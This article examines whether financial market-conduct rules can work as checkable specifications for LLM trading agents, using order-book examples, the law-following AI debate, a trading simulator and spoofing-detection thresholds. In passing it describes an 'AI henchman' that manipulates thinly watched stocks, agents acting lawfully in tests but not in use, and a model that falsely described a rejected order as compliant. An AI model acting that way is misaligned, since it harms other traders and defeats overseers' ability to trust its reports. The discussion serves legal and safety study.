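# Market-conduct rules as behavioral specifications for autonomous trading agents

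## Order books, trading agents and the rules they meet

Market-conduct rules are the laws, regulations and exchange rules on how people and firms may trade in financial markets and how brokers must treat their clients. For example, they forbid orders that mislead other traders, bar brokers from trading ahead of clients, and require brokers to look for good prices. Legislators and regulators wrote most of them with people in mind, such as traders who have intentions, brokers who exercise judgment, and supervisors who can ask an employee for an explanation. Since 2026, retail brokers have let customers hand their trading to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. With the right tools, an LLM can read market data and place orders without a person approving each one.

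A behavioral specification is a written statement of what an agent must and must not do, precise enough for a developer or an auditor to check the agent's conduct against it. Some rules written for human traders nearly meet this standard already. A limit of 1,000 shares per order, for example, takes one line of code. A duty to seek the most favorable terms "reasonably available" is harder to translate, and a ban that depends on the trader's intent is harder still, because the record of orders contains prices, sizes and times but not intentions. All of these rules apply to the same few actions, namely placing, changing and cancelling orders.

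### The order book

An order book is the live list of unfilled buy and sell orders for one instrument, for example the shares of a single company. The exchange sorts the list by price. Suppose that at some moment the book for a stock looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.05 | 400 |
| Sell | $20.04 | 300 |
| Sell | $20.03 | 200 |
| Buy | $20.01 | 300 |
| Buy | $20.00 | 500 |
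| Buy | $19.99 | 600 |

The highest price anyone is offering to pay, $20.01, is the bid. The lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell, $20.03, is the ask. The two-cent gap between them is the spread, and the midpoint is $20.02. Depth is the number of shares waiting to trade. Here it is 300 at the bid, 1,400 on the whole buy side and 900 on the whole sell side. Traders watch depth because a large buy side suggests demand and perhaps a rising price, and deceptive orders are worth placing because traders watch it.

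A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. A market order to buy 400 shares takes the 200 shares at $20.03 and then 200 of the 300 at $20.04, for an average of $20.035. The buyer has paid 1.5 cents per share above the midpoint, or $6 in all, to trade immediately. The ask is now $20.04 and the spread has widened to three cents.

A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. If the same buyer had sent a limit order for 400 shares at $20.03, only 200 would have traded, which is called a partial fill. The other 200 would stay in the book at $20.03 as the new best bid until a seller took them or the buyer cancelled. Resting orders with better prices trade first, and orders at the same price trade in order of arrival, a rule called price-time priority. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) builds a simulated stock market for language models with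 price-time priority, partial fills and a book that persists from one round to the next.

Most orders in modern electronic markets are cancelled, including most orders from legitimate traders. The clearest example is the market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose a market maker bids for 100 shares at $20.01 and offers 100 at $20.03. If both orders fill, it makes $2. If news then lowers the stock's value to $19.97, a faster trader will sell the market maker 100 shares at $20.01 unless it withdraws its bid. The market maker would lose $4, the profit from two successful rounds. It therefore cancels its orders and posts new prices whenever the market moves. If the market moves twenty times between fills and the market maker replaces both orders each time, it cancels forty orders to complete one trade.

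Investors also cancel orders. A fund that wants 5,000 shares may place a limit order below the market and, as the price rises, replace it several times at higher prices before it trades. A trader who would take 500 shares from any of four exchanges may post orders on all four and cancel the rest after the first fill. A high cancellation rate is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing on its own. Spoofing, perhaps the best-known order-book offense, consists of bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. It is hard to write a specification for it because innocent market makers, like spoofers, cancel nearly all their orders.

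Many small investors' orders never rest in a public book. The Information reported in July 2026 that Robinhood, an American retail broker, charges no commission on stocks and receives payments from the trading firms and exchanges to which it sends customers' orders. The trading firms aim to profit partly from the spread, and do best when a retail order is unlikely to signal a wider move in the price. Orders from AI agents might be worth less to these firms if the agents react to news faster than people do, or more if their strategies are easy to anticipate. In July, agent trading on Robinhood was too new for the firms to judge.

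### Scripted algorithms, RL agents and LLM agents

Software has placed orders for decades, so automation is not new to regulators. Kinds of trading program differ in where their behavior comes from, and therefore in where a rule would have to be added.

A scripted algorithm's behavior comes from code that a programmer wrote. A simple execution algorithm might divide a purchase of 10,000 shares into 100 slices and send one every three minutes, cancelling any slice that has not traded when the next is due. The program can still surprise its owner because of a bug or conditions nobody foresaw. But if it cancels an order, some line of code caused the cancellation, and an investigator with access to the code can find that line and ask who wrote it and why.

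Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which a program learns the actions that earn the most reward. The designer decides what the program observes (such as the order book and its own holdings), which actions it can take, and how to calculate the reward, often from the change in the account's value at each step. The program then trades through many simulated sessions and shifts toward actions that earned more reward. It learns its tactics without anyone writing them, and they can differ from what theory predicts. Lopez-Lira describes work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2022) in which market makers trained this way raised their markups when the cost of trading against better-informed counterparties fell, the reverse of the equilibrium prediction. A conduct rule can affect an RL agent only through what the designer builds: the reward, the permitted actions, the simulated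 market or some outside check on its orders.

An LLM trading agent is a large language model with tools to read market data and place or cancel orders. Its behavior comes partly from its developer's training, first to continue text and then to follow instructions, and partly from the instructions and data it receives at the time. One of Lopez-Lira's agents was told little more than that it was a speculator trying to profit from market inefficiencies. Following a strategy that was not in the experiment's code, the agent divided an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5% to value the share at $28, noted that the market price was $29, and placed a limit order to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

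Lopez-Lira found that such agents kept to the trading style in their prompts, whether value investor, momentum trader or market maker, even when it lost them money. He concludes that they follow instructions accurately by default and do not inherently maximize profit. This is encouraging, since a conduct rule is also an instruction, but it does not settle whether agents would obey such rules. The agents traded in a simulation, the study dates from April 2025, and a trading style is easier to keep to than a prohibition that hinders the agent's goal.

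The three kinds of agent also overlap, since developers use RL to train language models, and a customer can ask an LLM to write a scripted algorithm and then leave the script running. They still differ somewhat in speed. Lopez-Lira ran his market in discrete rounds because language models responded too slowly for real-time order processing, which suggests that LLM agents will, for now, more often be investors than high-speed market makers.

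### What customers can use now

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on May 27, 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026) called it the first major US retail brokerage to do so. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI model use outside services. The customer opens a separate account, funds it, and links an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. The agent can read the positions, balances and order history in all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one. The customer gets a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

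The early tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* let an agent fetch real-time quotes for up to 20 stocks, look up positions and past orders, simulate an order to see any warnings, and place or cancel an order. The agent could only buy stocks and sell those it held. Customers give instructions in ordinary English. One example in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is close to a script, telling the agent to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Another leaves nearly every decision to the model, asking it to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Customers can tell the agent to trade without asking for approval, but under Robinhood's terms they remain responsible for those trades.

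Robinhood soon added options, and the comparison site Finder lists crypto as well. On September 29 the company announced Robinhood Agents, a version inside its own app for people who have never connected an AI model to anything. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of its roughly 29 million customers would have access starting that week, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. In its own announcement, Robinhood promised the agents only to eligible US customers, and only "soon". By late October its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, invited customers to set up an agent in the app, with approval of each trade switched on by default. Loops, a feature that would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock, had not yet launched.

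Use is growing from a small base. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July and, according to Robinhood (2026), over 150,000 by late September, or about one for every 190 customers. The company also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts probably misread this figure in saying that agents were "transacting" that often, because checking a quote can count as a tool use, and 30 million a day is about 200 per account. A Robinhood executive told The Information in July that customers were mostly experimenting. Some used the accounts for research and hardly traded, while others competed against their agents or had agents compete against each other to see which did better.

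Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that let users connect agents through MCP. Coinbase, the crypto exchange, launched its service in June 2026 for spot trading (buying and selling the coins themselves) and derivatives, with stocks planned. Customers could confine an agent to an isolated portfolio from the start, but Coinbase promised other controls, including a maximum trade size, for later. In November it let the agents of eligible customers outside the United States trade derivatives on the Deribit exchange, including perpetuals, which are futures without an expiry date. According to The Defiant's *Coinbase Opens Deribit-Powered Perpetuals to AI Agents* (2026), whether a person approves each trade depends on the AI app that the customer has connected, which Coinbase did not write.

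Professional markets are adopting trading agents more slowly. Traders who spoke to Risk.net for St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an interest in that forecast, but a survey covered in Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) is consistent with it. Nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production, but there were few signs of autonomy. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics company Nansen, told Fortune that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028, as Ang reported in *Who's trading your crypto?* (2026). He also has a commercial interest in his forecast. The two forecasts need not conflict, since he was talking about crypto, where individuals can connect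 an agent right away, while an asset manager's trading desk must first satisfy its clients and compliance department.

### Who makes the rules

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates markets in stocks, bonds and the options on them, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and most swaps. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes and enforces rules for brokers under the SEC's oversight, and the National Futures Association does similar work in futures. Exchanges also have their own rulebooks and can fine or suspend those who break them. In the European Union, the Parliament and the Council pass the main laws, the European Securities and Markets Authority drafts technical standards and guidance, and national authorities do most of the supervising and punishing. The United Kingdom kept much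 of the EU's law when it left, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now writes and enforces many of the detailed rules. Several of these bodies can regulate the same company. Robinhood's US brokerage operates under the SEC and FINRA, its futures business under the CFTC, and its UK arm under the FCA, so an agent that switches from trading a stock to trading a stock-index future comes under a different regulator even if its prompt stays the same.

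The rules fall into five families. Manipulation rules, which cover spoofing, forbid orders and trades that give others a false picture of supply, demand or price. Front-running rules forbid using knowledge of a client's pending order to trade for one's own benefit. Best-execution rules require a broker to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available for a client's order. Supervision and market-access rules require firms to oversee their people and systems and to check orders before they reach the market. Surveillance and record-keeping rules require firms and exchanges to keep records of trading activity and search them for suspicious patterns.

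These families of rules do not all bind the same people. The ban on manipulation applies to anyone who trades, including a retail customer with an agent and a few hundred dollars, while the duties of best execution and supervision fall on firms. Some rules therefore directly limit what a customer's agent may do with its own orders, while others affect the agent only through the broker's conduct.

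## What a conduct rule must contain to work as a specification

Anyone who builds a trading agent must decide what it should do when a profitable order would break a rule. Legal scholars have proposed designing all AI agents to obey existing law. The debate over that proposal helps show what a rule must contain before software can follow it.

### The proposal to build law into AI systems

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent should serve its principal (the person it works for) only within the law and refuse illegal orders. It contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but treats legal prohibitions only as risks to its principal. A henchman told to maximize profit might leave a closely watched stock alone and manipulate an obscure one, where a penalty is less likely.

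Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models make another approach possible, because they can already read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language with some reliability, and can look up changes. In their proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents without necessarily giving them the rights of a legal person. Some critics object that an agent is only a tool. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

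O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethical principles chosen by the developer, partly because legislators in a democracy have a better claim than a company's staff to decide what agents may do. People also largely agree on where to find the law, legal rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims, and courts can settle disputes about them. But O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask agents to obey every law perfectly. They consider the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law much more important than niche fields. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest in government, and are unsure when to require it elsewhere.

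Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the wider field and describe three pathways:

- The content of law can be the target. A trading agent would refrain from insider trading, for example, whether or not the statute applies to software.
- Methods of legal interpretation can guide an agent through unclear instructions. An agent whose instructions say only "respect privacy" might look at similar past cases and at the purpose of the instruction.
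- Legal relationships can serve as models. An assistant that handles a user's money could follow the law on human agents and trustees, which means staying within its authority, avoiding conflicts of interest and asking when an instruction is unclear.

Market-conduct rules mainly supply the content of a specification, though vague rules also need interpretation. The developer must still decide which jurisdiction's law the agent should follow. Suppose a customer in London uses an American company's agent, running on a server in Ireland, to buy a stock listed in New York. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the developer, the user, the servers and the people affected as possible grounds for choosing the applicable law. The developer must also choose a method of interpretation and decide how much assurance of compliance is enough, from a high probability to a formal guarantee. Kolt and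 colleagues regard legal compliance as a minimum, since an agent can obey every law and still treat people badly.

### Objections and replies

Critics point out that law is often ambiguous. Kolt and colleagues answer that all natural-language instructions are, including those that AI companies write for their models, and that law at least has precedents and rules of interpretation to reduce the ambiguity. This is a good reason to prefer law to a company's list of principles, but it does not make a rule precise enough to test. A court may settle the meaning of a trading rule years after the trade, while the agent needs an answer before it sends the order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore argues that law must take a form that agents' conduct can conform to, and that some mechanism must apply it at the time of each act.

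*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law will find conduct that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. An agent trained on the spirit of the law will need moral and social judgment, which brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. Kolt and colleagues suggest training agents in accepted legal reasoning, and perhaps getting them to treat the law as a standard for their own conduct instead of a set of penalties to avoid. They concede that current systems do not reason about law well enough.

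A limit of 1,000 shares per order shows why the objection matters and how it can be partly answered. An agent buying 5,000 shares can send five orders. This does no harm if the limit exists to catch typing errors, but it evades the limit if the purpose is to restrict the size of the position. The agent cannot tell which purpose applies from the wording alone. One sentence stating the purpose would settle this, and writing it does not require a theory of human values. Many market rules have similarly narrow technical purposes. The objection is harder to answer for a ban on "manipulation", because traders and regulators disagree about which conduct is unfair.

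Hernandez Delgado also finds no technical reason to think that law is easier to build into a model than any other constraints, and warns that agents may behave lawfully in tests but differently in use. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods give no strong guarantee of lawful behavior. A well-written rule cannot fix this, but it lets an auditor apply the same check to live orders as to test orders, so an agent that behaved well only in tests would leave evidence in its trading record.

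*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes further objections raised at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and agents that comply automatically could cause rules to be applied more strictly than legislators ever expected. This concern is weak for a limit that an exchange already enforces on every order, but stronger for a vague prohibition, because an agent that stays far from any possible breach will also give up many lawful trades. Some participants feared that duties on agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them. The proposal would add these duties while leaving developers and users with their own responsibilities.

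### Taking a rule apart

Whether a rule can serve as a specification depends on whom it binds, what conduct it covers, what state of mind it requires, what exceptions it allows, and what record would prove a breach. The table applies these questions to simplified versions of three rules. The same-day resale ban in mainland China's stock market prohibits investors from selling shares on the day they buy them.

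| | Same-day resale ban | Spoofing ban | Record-keeping duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anyone who sells the stock | Anyone who trades | The broker |
| Conduct | Selling shares bought that day | Bidding or offering | Failing to keep order records for the set period |
| State of mind | None | Intent to cancel before execution | None |
| Exceptions | Shares held from earlier days | None in the definition | Records older than the set period |
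| Proof of a breach | The day's purchases and sales | Orders and cancellations, plus evidence of intent | A gap in the archive |

The resale ban is nearly complete as written. A programmer would still want to know when the trading day ends and whether a sale counts from when the order is placed or when the trade is executed, but the rule's drafters can answer such questions once for everyone.

The spoofing ban separates unlawful orders from lawful ones almost entirely by whether the trader intends to cancel them. Without the intent requirement, the rule would forbid all bidding and offering. The definition needs no exception for honest market makers because they place each order without intending to cancel it. A developer who cannot observe intent must use an observable substitute, which will almost certainly prohibit some lawful trades or allow some unlawful ones.

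A conduct rule must state whom it binds. A broker that buys a stock for itself just ahead of a client's large order may be front-running, while a retail customer who buys the same stock at the same moment is not, even if the two orders are identical in price and size. An agent therefore needs to know whose money it is trading and whose orders it can see. Kolt (2026) observes in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents are subjects of law in practice, whatever their formal status, because what they do either complies with a law or violates it. This is enough for a specification, which can tell an agent to act as a broker or a customer would have to act and leave the courts to decide who pays for a breach.

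The agent may also lack access to a record that exists. A broker's ledger may show that an account bought 100 shares this morning, but an agent that sees only the total holding cannot work out how many it may sell. The rule is then precise enough for the auditor to apply, but the agent cannot follow it reliably.

### Four types of rule

Rules differ most in how much information it takes to check them, and by this measure they fall roughly into four types.

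The simplest conduct rules are limits that a program can check on a single order by comparing it with a number, such as a maximum of 1,000 shares. The program may first have to look up the account's holdings or yesterday's closing price.

Other rules concern patterns across many orders, each of which may be lawful on its own. Churning is excessive trading by a broker in a client's account, typically to earn commissions. Suppose an account holds $20,000 on average, and each month the broker sells some stocks and buys $15,000 of others. No single purchase looks strange, but over a year they total $180,000, nine times the average value of the account. To turn the ban on churning into a test, someone must choose the period, the measure and the threshold, and decide how to treat a client who asked for frequent trading. The test also applies to a history of trades, so it isn't clear which order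 the agent should have refused.

Standards such as "reasonable diligence", which FINRA's best-execution rule requires of brokers looking for the best market for a client's order, leave open how much diligence is enough. For example, it may be unclear whether a broker can compare prices on two exchanges or must check ten. One way to decide is to ask a language model what people would consider reasonable. In their workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study that found models' and people's judgments about negligence remarkably similar. Both the models and human jurors gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. An agent that judges precautions this way might conclude that two exchanges are enough because most brokers check two, even though checking the other eight would cost almost nothing.

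The proceedings also mention a statistical standard, under which an AI system acts unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same activity. For trading, an auditor could compare an agent's prices with those that other brokers obtained on similar orders. This comparison would give the developer a numerical target, but it requires many orders and is little help in judging whether the agent handled any one of them reasonably.

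Duties of process, such as supervision and record-keeping, govern how a firm is run. A firm can breach them without making an improper trade, for example by deleting its order records too early or by letting nobody review an agent's activity. A program can easily check that a supervisor opened an alert within a day and marked it as resolved, but not that the supervisor thought about the trades, so a duty to supervise *reasonably* is also partly a standard. The agent's part in these duties is mostly to leave a usable record, including the instructions it received, the data it read and the orders it tried to send.

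### Rules that translate directly into code

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which a program checks every order from a language model before executing it. The settings are simplified versions of the rules in the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong, plus two invented sets of rules, one lax and one strict. Three of the checks show how little code the simplest type of rule needs.

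A daily price band forbids trading too far from the previous day's closing price. If *p* is the current price, *p*₀ the previous close and *b* the width of the band, an order passes only if

|*p* / *p*₀ − 1| ≤ *b*

In one session under the Chinese setting, where *b* is 10%, the previous close was $102.30 and the price had jumped to $118.10. A model holding 900 shares tried to sell them all. The price had risen by 118.10 / 102.30 − 1, or 15.4%, so the program rejected the order. The highest permitted price was $102.30 × 1.10 = $112.53. The simulator fills orders only at the current price, so an order of any size would have failed and the model could only wait. (A real exchange with such a band would not let the price reach $118.10. The simulator includes large jumps on purpose, to exercise the rule.)

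The same order also broke the resale ban. If *L* is the number of shares the account holds, *B* the number it bought that day and *q* the number it wants to sell, the order passes only if

*q* ≤ max(*L* − *B*, 0)

The account had bought 100 of its 900 shares that day, so it could sell at most 800. The model could have detected the price-band breach from the figures in its prompt, but it could not have worked out the 800-share limit, because the prompt left out the day's purchases. Other experiments with the simulator measured how often models submit such orders, not whether the rules are clear.

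A leverage cap limits the size of an account's positions relative to its own money. It matters most for short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. With *c* for cash and *S* for the number of shares already sold short, the account's equity is *E* = *c* + (*L* − *S*) × *p*. A new short sale of *q* shares passes only if the market permits short selling, the equity is positive, and

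(*L* + *S* + *q*) × *p* / *E* ≤ λ

where λ is the cap, set at 2 in the American setting. Take an account with $60,000 in cash and 500 shares at $100, and no short position. Its equity is $110,000. If the agent tries to sell 2,000 shares short, the left side is 2,500 × $100 / $110,000, or about 2.27, and the order fails. A short sale of 1,700 shares gives exactly 2 and passes.

If the price then rises to $110, the account loses equity because it owes 1,200 more shares than it holds. The sale of 1,700 borrowed shares brought its cash to $230,000, so its equity is now $230,000 − 1,200 × $110 = $98,000. Its positions are worth 2,200 × $110 = $242,000, about 2.47 times the equity. The account is now over the cap, although the agent has done nothing since its permitted order. In Luo and colleagues' simulator this has no consequence, because the program checks the cap only when an agent opens a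 new short sale. A specification for real trading would have to state whether the agent must reduce its positions, by how much and how soon. The answer is not obvious, because forced buying could push the price up further.

All three formulas are exact, but someone must still decide which price counts as the previous close, when a trading day begins and which assets count toward equity. Real rules may also contain exceptions, for newly listed companies for instance, and each adds a condition and another piece of data. But this is ordinary engineering work, and two competent programmers with the same definitions should produce checks that agree on every order.

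### The case for starting with finance

Finance is well suited to testing legal rules as specifications because brokers and exchanges record when each order arrived, changed, traded or disappeared, so an auditor can replay an agent's conduct against a rule. Few other fields have such records. Nobody keeps a comparable log of whether an assistant gave misleading advice or a negotiator made an unfair threat. The evidence can be better for a language-model agent than for a human trader, since the agent's developer can also store the documents it read and the text it produced before each order. That text needs independent checking. In the rejected sale above, the model's text included the 15.4% rise and the 10% band but still described the order as complying with every constraint.

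The United States banned the manipulation of securities prices in 1934, and regulators have since brought many cases that provide worked examples of forbidden conduct. These cases have limited use as test material. Regulators choose which cases to bring and probably favor clear ones, and many cases settle without a court ruling on the hard question. The files also contain few examples of conduct that looked suspicious but turned out to be lawful. Developers need those examples most, because they show where the boundary lies. Order records are incomplete too. If a customer runs one agent at each of two brokers, each broker's files show only part of the customer's trading.

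The larger difficulty is that the most precise rules are mostly not the most important ones. A price band or a resale ban is a local technical measure, the kind of niche law that O'Keefe and colleagues rank low. Fraud and manipulation rank much higher because they can be crimes, but the prohibitions on them depend on intent or on the meaning of a pattern. An agent could pass every check in the simulator and still spoof. Luo and colleagues include spoofing in a separate surveillance test, where the program that generates the trading records labels large cancelled orders as spoofing. They state that this label does not measure deceptive intent.

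One option for a developer is to write a rule stricter than the law. An agent that may never have a buy order and a sell order in the same stock at the same time cannot carry out the usual form of spoofing, in which deceptive orders on one side of the book help a genuine order on the other. A program can check every order against this rule without judging intent. The rule would barely hinder an agent that invests a retail customer's savings. A market maker could not work under it, so a specification for market makers has to address the harder question of which cancelled orders are deceptive.

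## Spoofing as a pattern in the order record

The intent-based ban on spoofing comes from American futures law. Section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Prohibited transactions*, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Congress added the ban in 2010, and it covers futures and swaps. The rules for American stocks and for European markets are more useful to a developer because they describe much the same conduct by its pattern or effect.

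### The legal definitions

The CFTC's 2013 guidance on the ban, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority*, gives four examples of spoofing: submitting or canceling orders to overload an exchange's quotation system, submitting or canceling orders to delay other people's trades, using multiple orders to create a false appearance of depth, and placing orders meant to push the price up or down artificially. False depth is the hardest of these to distinguish from a market maker's ordinary business.

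Some trade groups asked the CFTC to limit the spoofing ban to traders who meant to mislead others. The CFTC refused because the statute requires only an intent to cancel, though recklessness is not enough. But under the CFTC's guidance, cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing. For example, a company may enter a larger order than its hedge requires, to be sure of trading enough, and then cancel the rest. A partial fill is not an automatic defense, since a trader who meant to cancel the whole order may have been too slow. The CFTC also does not have to show a pattern, because a single order can break the law if the trader had the prohibited intent.

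For stocks, FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* lists observable facts instead. Brokers may not engage in or facilitate a "frequent pattern" in which a party places several limit orders at different prices on one side of the market, supply and demand change, the party trades on the other side, and the party then cancels the first orders. This is layering, a form of spoofing that uses deceptive orders at several prices. The rule also covers a pattern that involves no cancellation. For example, when the best bid is $20.01 and the best ask is $20.03, a party might bid $20.02 and, after another trader joins the new bid, sell to that trader at $20.02, a cent more than the old bid.

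FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-22* confirms that this rule does not expressly require intent and that the sequence of events does not matter. Ordinary cases can take several years, so for clear ones FINRA can now hold a hearing within about 15 days and order a broker to stop giving a client access to the market. A retail customer whose agent layers orders could therefore lose access, even though the rule binds only the broker.

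The European Union (2024) defines manipulation mainly by effect. Under Article 12 of its Market Abuse Regulation, an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Traders can avoid this definition by showing that they both had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the national authority has formally accepted. Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lists warning signs that do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves, including how far orders change the visible book and are removed before execution.

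The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) includes intent in its description of layering and spoofing. The trader places multiple or large orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, in order to trade on the other side, and then removes the orders placed "with no intention to be executed". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../* (2026) keeps this description almost word for word. It adds that authorities may look for manipulation over periods longer or shorter than a trading day, which matters especially for algorithms. The changes took effect on August 5, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026).

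### How false orders move a price

Suppose again that a stock's best bid is $20.01 and its best ask $20.03, with 1,400 shares waiting on the buy side and 900 on the sell side. A spoofer who owns 200 shares could sell them at once for $20.01. Instead the spoofer offers them at $20.02 and, with no intention of buying, enters two buy orders, one for 1,500 shares at $20.00 and one for 1,500 at $19.99. The book now shows 4,400 shares wanted and 1,100 for sale. A trader who was waiting to buy at $20.01 sees four times as much demand as supply, expects the price to rise, and pays $20.02. The spoofer then cancels both buy orders.

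The spoofer has gained one cent on each of 200 shares, or $2, and the buyer has paid a cent more per share than planned. The risk was low because a seller would have had to fill the orders for 300 shares at $20.01, and then the 500 already waiting at $20.00, before reaching the false orders. With so little profit per round, spoofing pays only on a larger scale or with many repetitions. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who had allegedly used an algorithm to place orders worth about $200 million and changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

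It is hard to measure the effect in a real market, because nobody knows what the price would have been without the false orders. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, therefore simulated a market with and without a spoofer. Some of their traders ignore the order book and price their orders from their own estimate of the asset's value. Others also learn from the book. Before bidding a price *P*, a learning trader estimates the chance that the bid will trade as

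*f*(*P*) = (*T* + *A*) / (*T* + *A* + *R*)

Here *T* is the number of recent bids at *P* or lower that traded, *A* is the number of recent sell orders at *P* or lower, and *R* is the number of recent bids at *P* or higher that failed. The trader then picks the price that maximizes (*V* − *P*) × *f*(*P*), where *V* is what the asset is worth to that trader.

A made-up example shows how a spoofer can exploit this formula. A buyer values a share at $20.10. At $20.00, *T* + *A* is 7 and *R* is 3, so a bid has a 70% chance of success and an expected gain of 10 × 0.7 = 7 cents. At $20.02, the counts are 8 and 2, so the chance is 80% and the expected gain is 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 cents. The buyer therefore bids $20.00. A spoofer then places 20 bids at $20.00, which go unfilled. *R* at that price rises to 23, the estimated chance falls to 7/30, or 23%, and the expected gain falls to 2.3 cents. The estimate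 for $20.02 stays the same because a failed bid doesn't count against higher bids. The buyer raises the bid to $20.02, although the share's value has not changed.

Wang and colleagues simulated markets of 28 and 65 traders for 10,000 time steps. From step 1,000, the spoofer kept a buy order for 200 units just below the best bid. Without the spoofer, each side of the book held only about 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger. For each setting, the researchers ran 20,000 pairs of simulations that were identical except for the false orders. The false orders raised prices in every setting, and by more in the smaller market. Where most traders learned from the book, the effect tended to grow because they took each other's higher bids as confirmation of the higher price.

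The learning traders' combined gains from trading fell by an average of 184 in the smaller market and 238 in the larger, measured in the model's currency. The traders who ignored the order book gained 19 and 40, respectively, because they could now sell to buyers who were willing to overpay. The net loss was about 0.9% of the greatest possible gains from trade in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger.

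The spoofer gained little. In a separate experiment, a trader bought one unit at a low price, waited 1,000 steps, and sold it when the price was high. This earned an average of 201.8 without spoofing and 206.1 with it in the smaller market, and 46.3 and 50.5 in the larger one. Other traders apparently lost far more than the spoofer gained, but the comparison is rough because the false orders in the first experiment stayed in the book for 9,000 steps. Spoofing is also safer in the model than in reality, because the simulated spoofer reacts instantly and its false orders never trade.

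When Wang and colleagues let traders change strategy in response to the spoofer, some stopped learning from the order book. In most settings, others continued because the book still contained useful information, so the market remained vulnerable to spoofing.

### Turning the ban into a test

Wang and colleagues doubt that a program can apply the legal definition and propose instead that exchanges hide the best few prices from everyone. In their simulations, this made spoofing less effective, but hiding too many prices deprived honest traders of information they needed. A developer or auditor cannot redesign the exchange, so they have to look for traces of spoofing in the order record.

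The $20.02 sale left four such traces. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the example assumes that the spoofer cancelled one second after the sale.

| Measurement | In the example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the orders relative to the depth already on that side | 3,000 / 1,400 = 2.1 | At least 2 |
| Distance from the best price | 1 and 2 cents | At least 1 cent |
| Trade by the same account on the opposite side while the orders are in the book | 200 shares sold at $20.02 | Any |
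| Time from that trade to cancellation | 1 second | At most 5 seconds |

The size of the orders matters because a small order would not change anyone's view of demand, and their distance from the best price matters because an order behind that price is visible but unlikely to trade. The trade on the opposite side suggests a motive, and the quick cancellation suggests that the large orders had served their purpose. The time between that trade and the cancellation is more informative than the order's total lifetime, because many honest orders are also short-lived.

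A program can calculate all four from the order record, but someone has to choose the thresholds. An order for 3,000 shares is huge in this book but would be unremarkable in the book of a very large company. Depth could mean all the orders on one side of the book or only those at the prices nearest the top. FINRA requires a frequent pattern without giving a number, so the specification also has to set how many repetitions count and over what period. Two competent programmers could make different choices and produce tests that give conflicting results for thousands of orders.

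### A market maker with the same record

Imagine two accounts that each leave this record in the stock on different days:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Offers 200 shares at $20.02 |
| 10:00:01 | Bids for 1,500 shares at $20.00 and 1,500 at $19.99 |
| 10:00:04 | Sells 200 shares at $20.02 |
| 10:00:05 | Cancels both bids |

One account belongs to the spoofer and the other to a market maker that also trades an exchange-traded fund holding this company's shares. Just before 10:00:01, the market maker sold fund shares that it did not own, which would cost it money if the company's stock rose. To offset that risk, it tried to buy 3,000 shares of the stock, bidding slightly below the market in the hope of a better price. Just before 10:00:05, it bought the fund shares back, so it no longer needed the stock and cancelled its bids. The 200 shares came from a separate program that offers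 small amounts of the stock all day.

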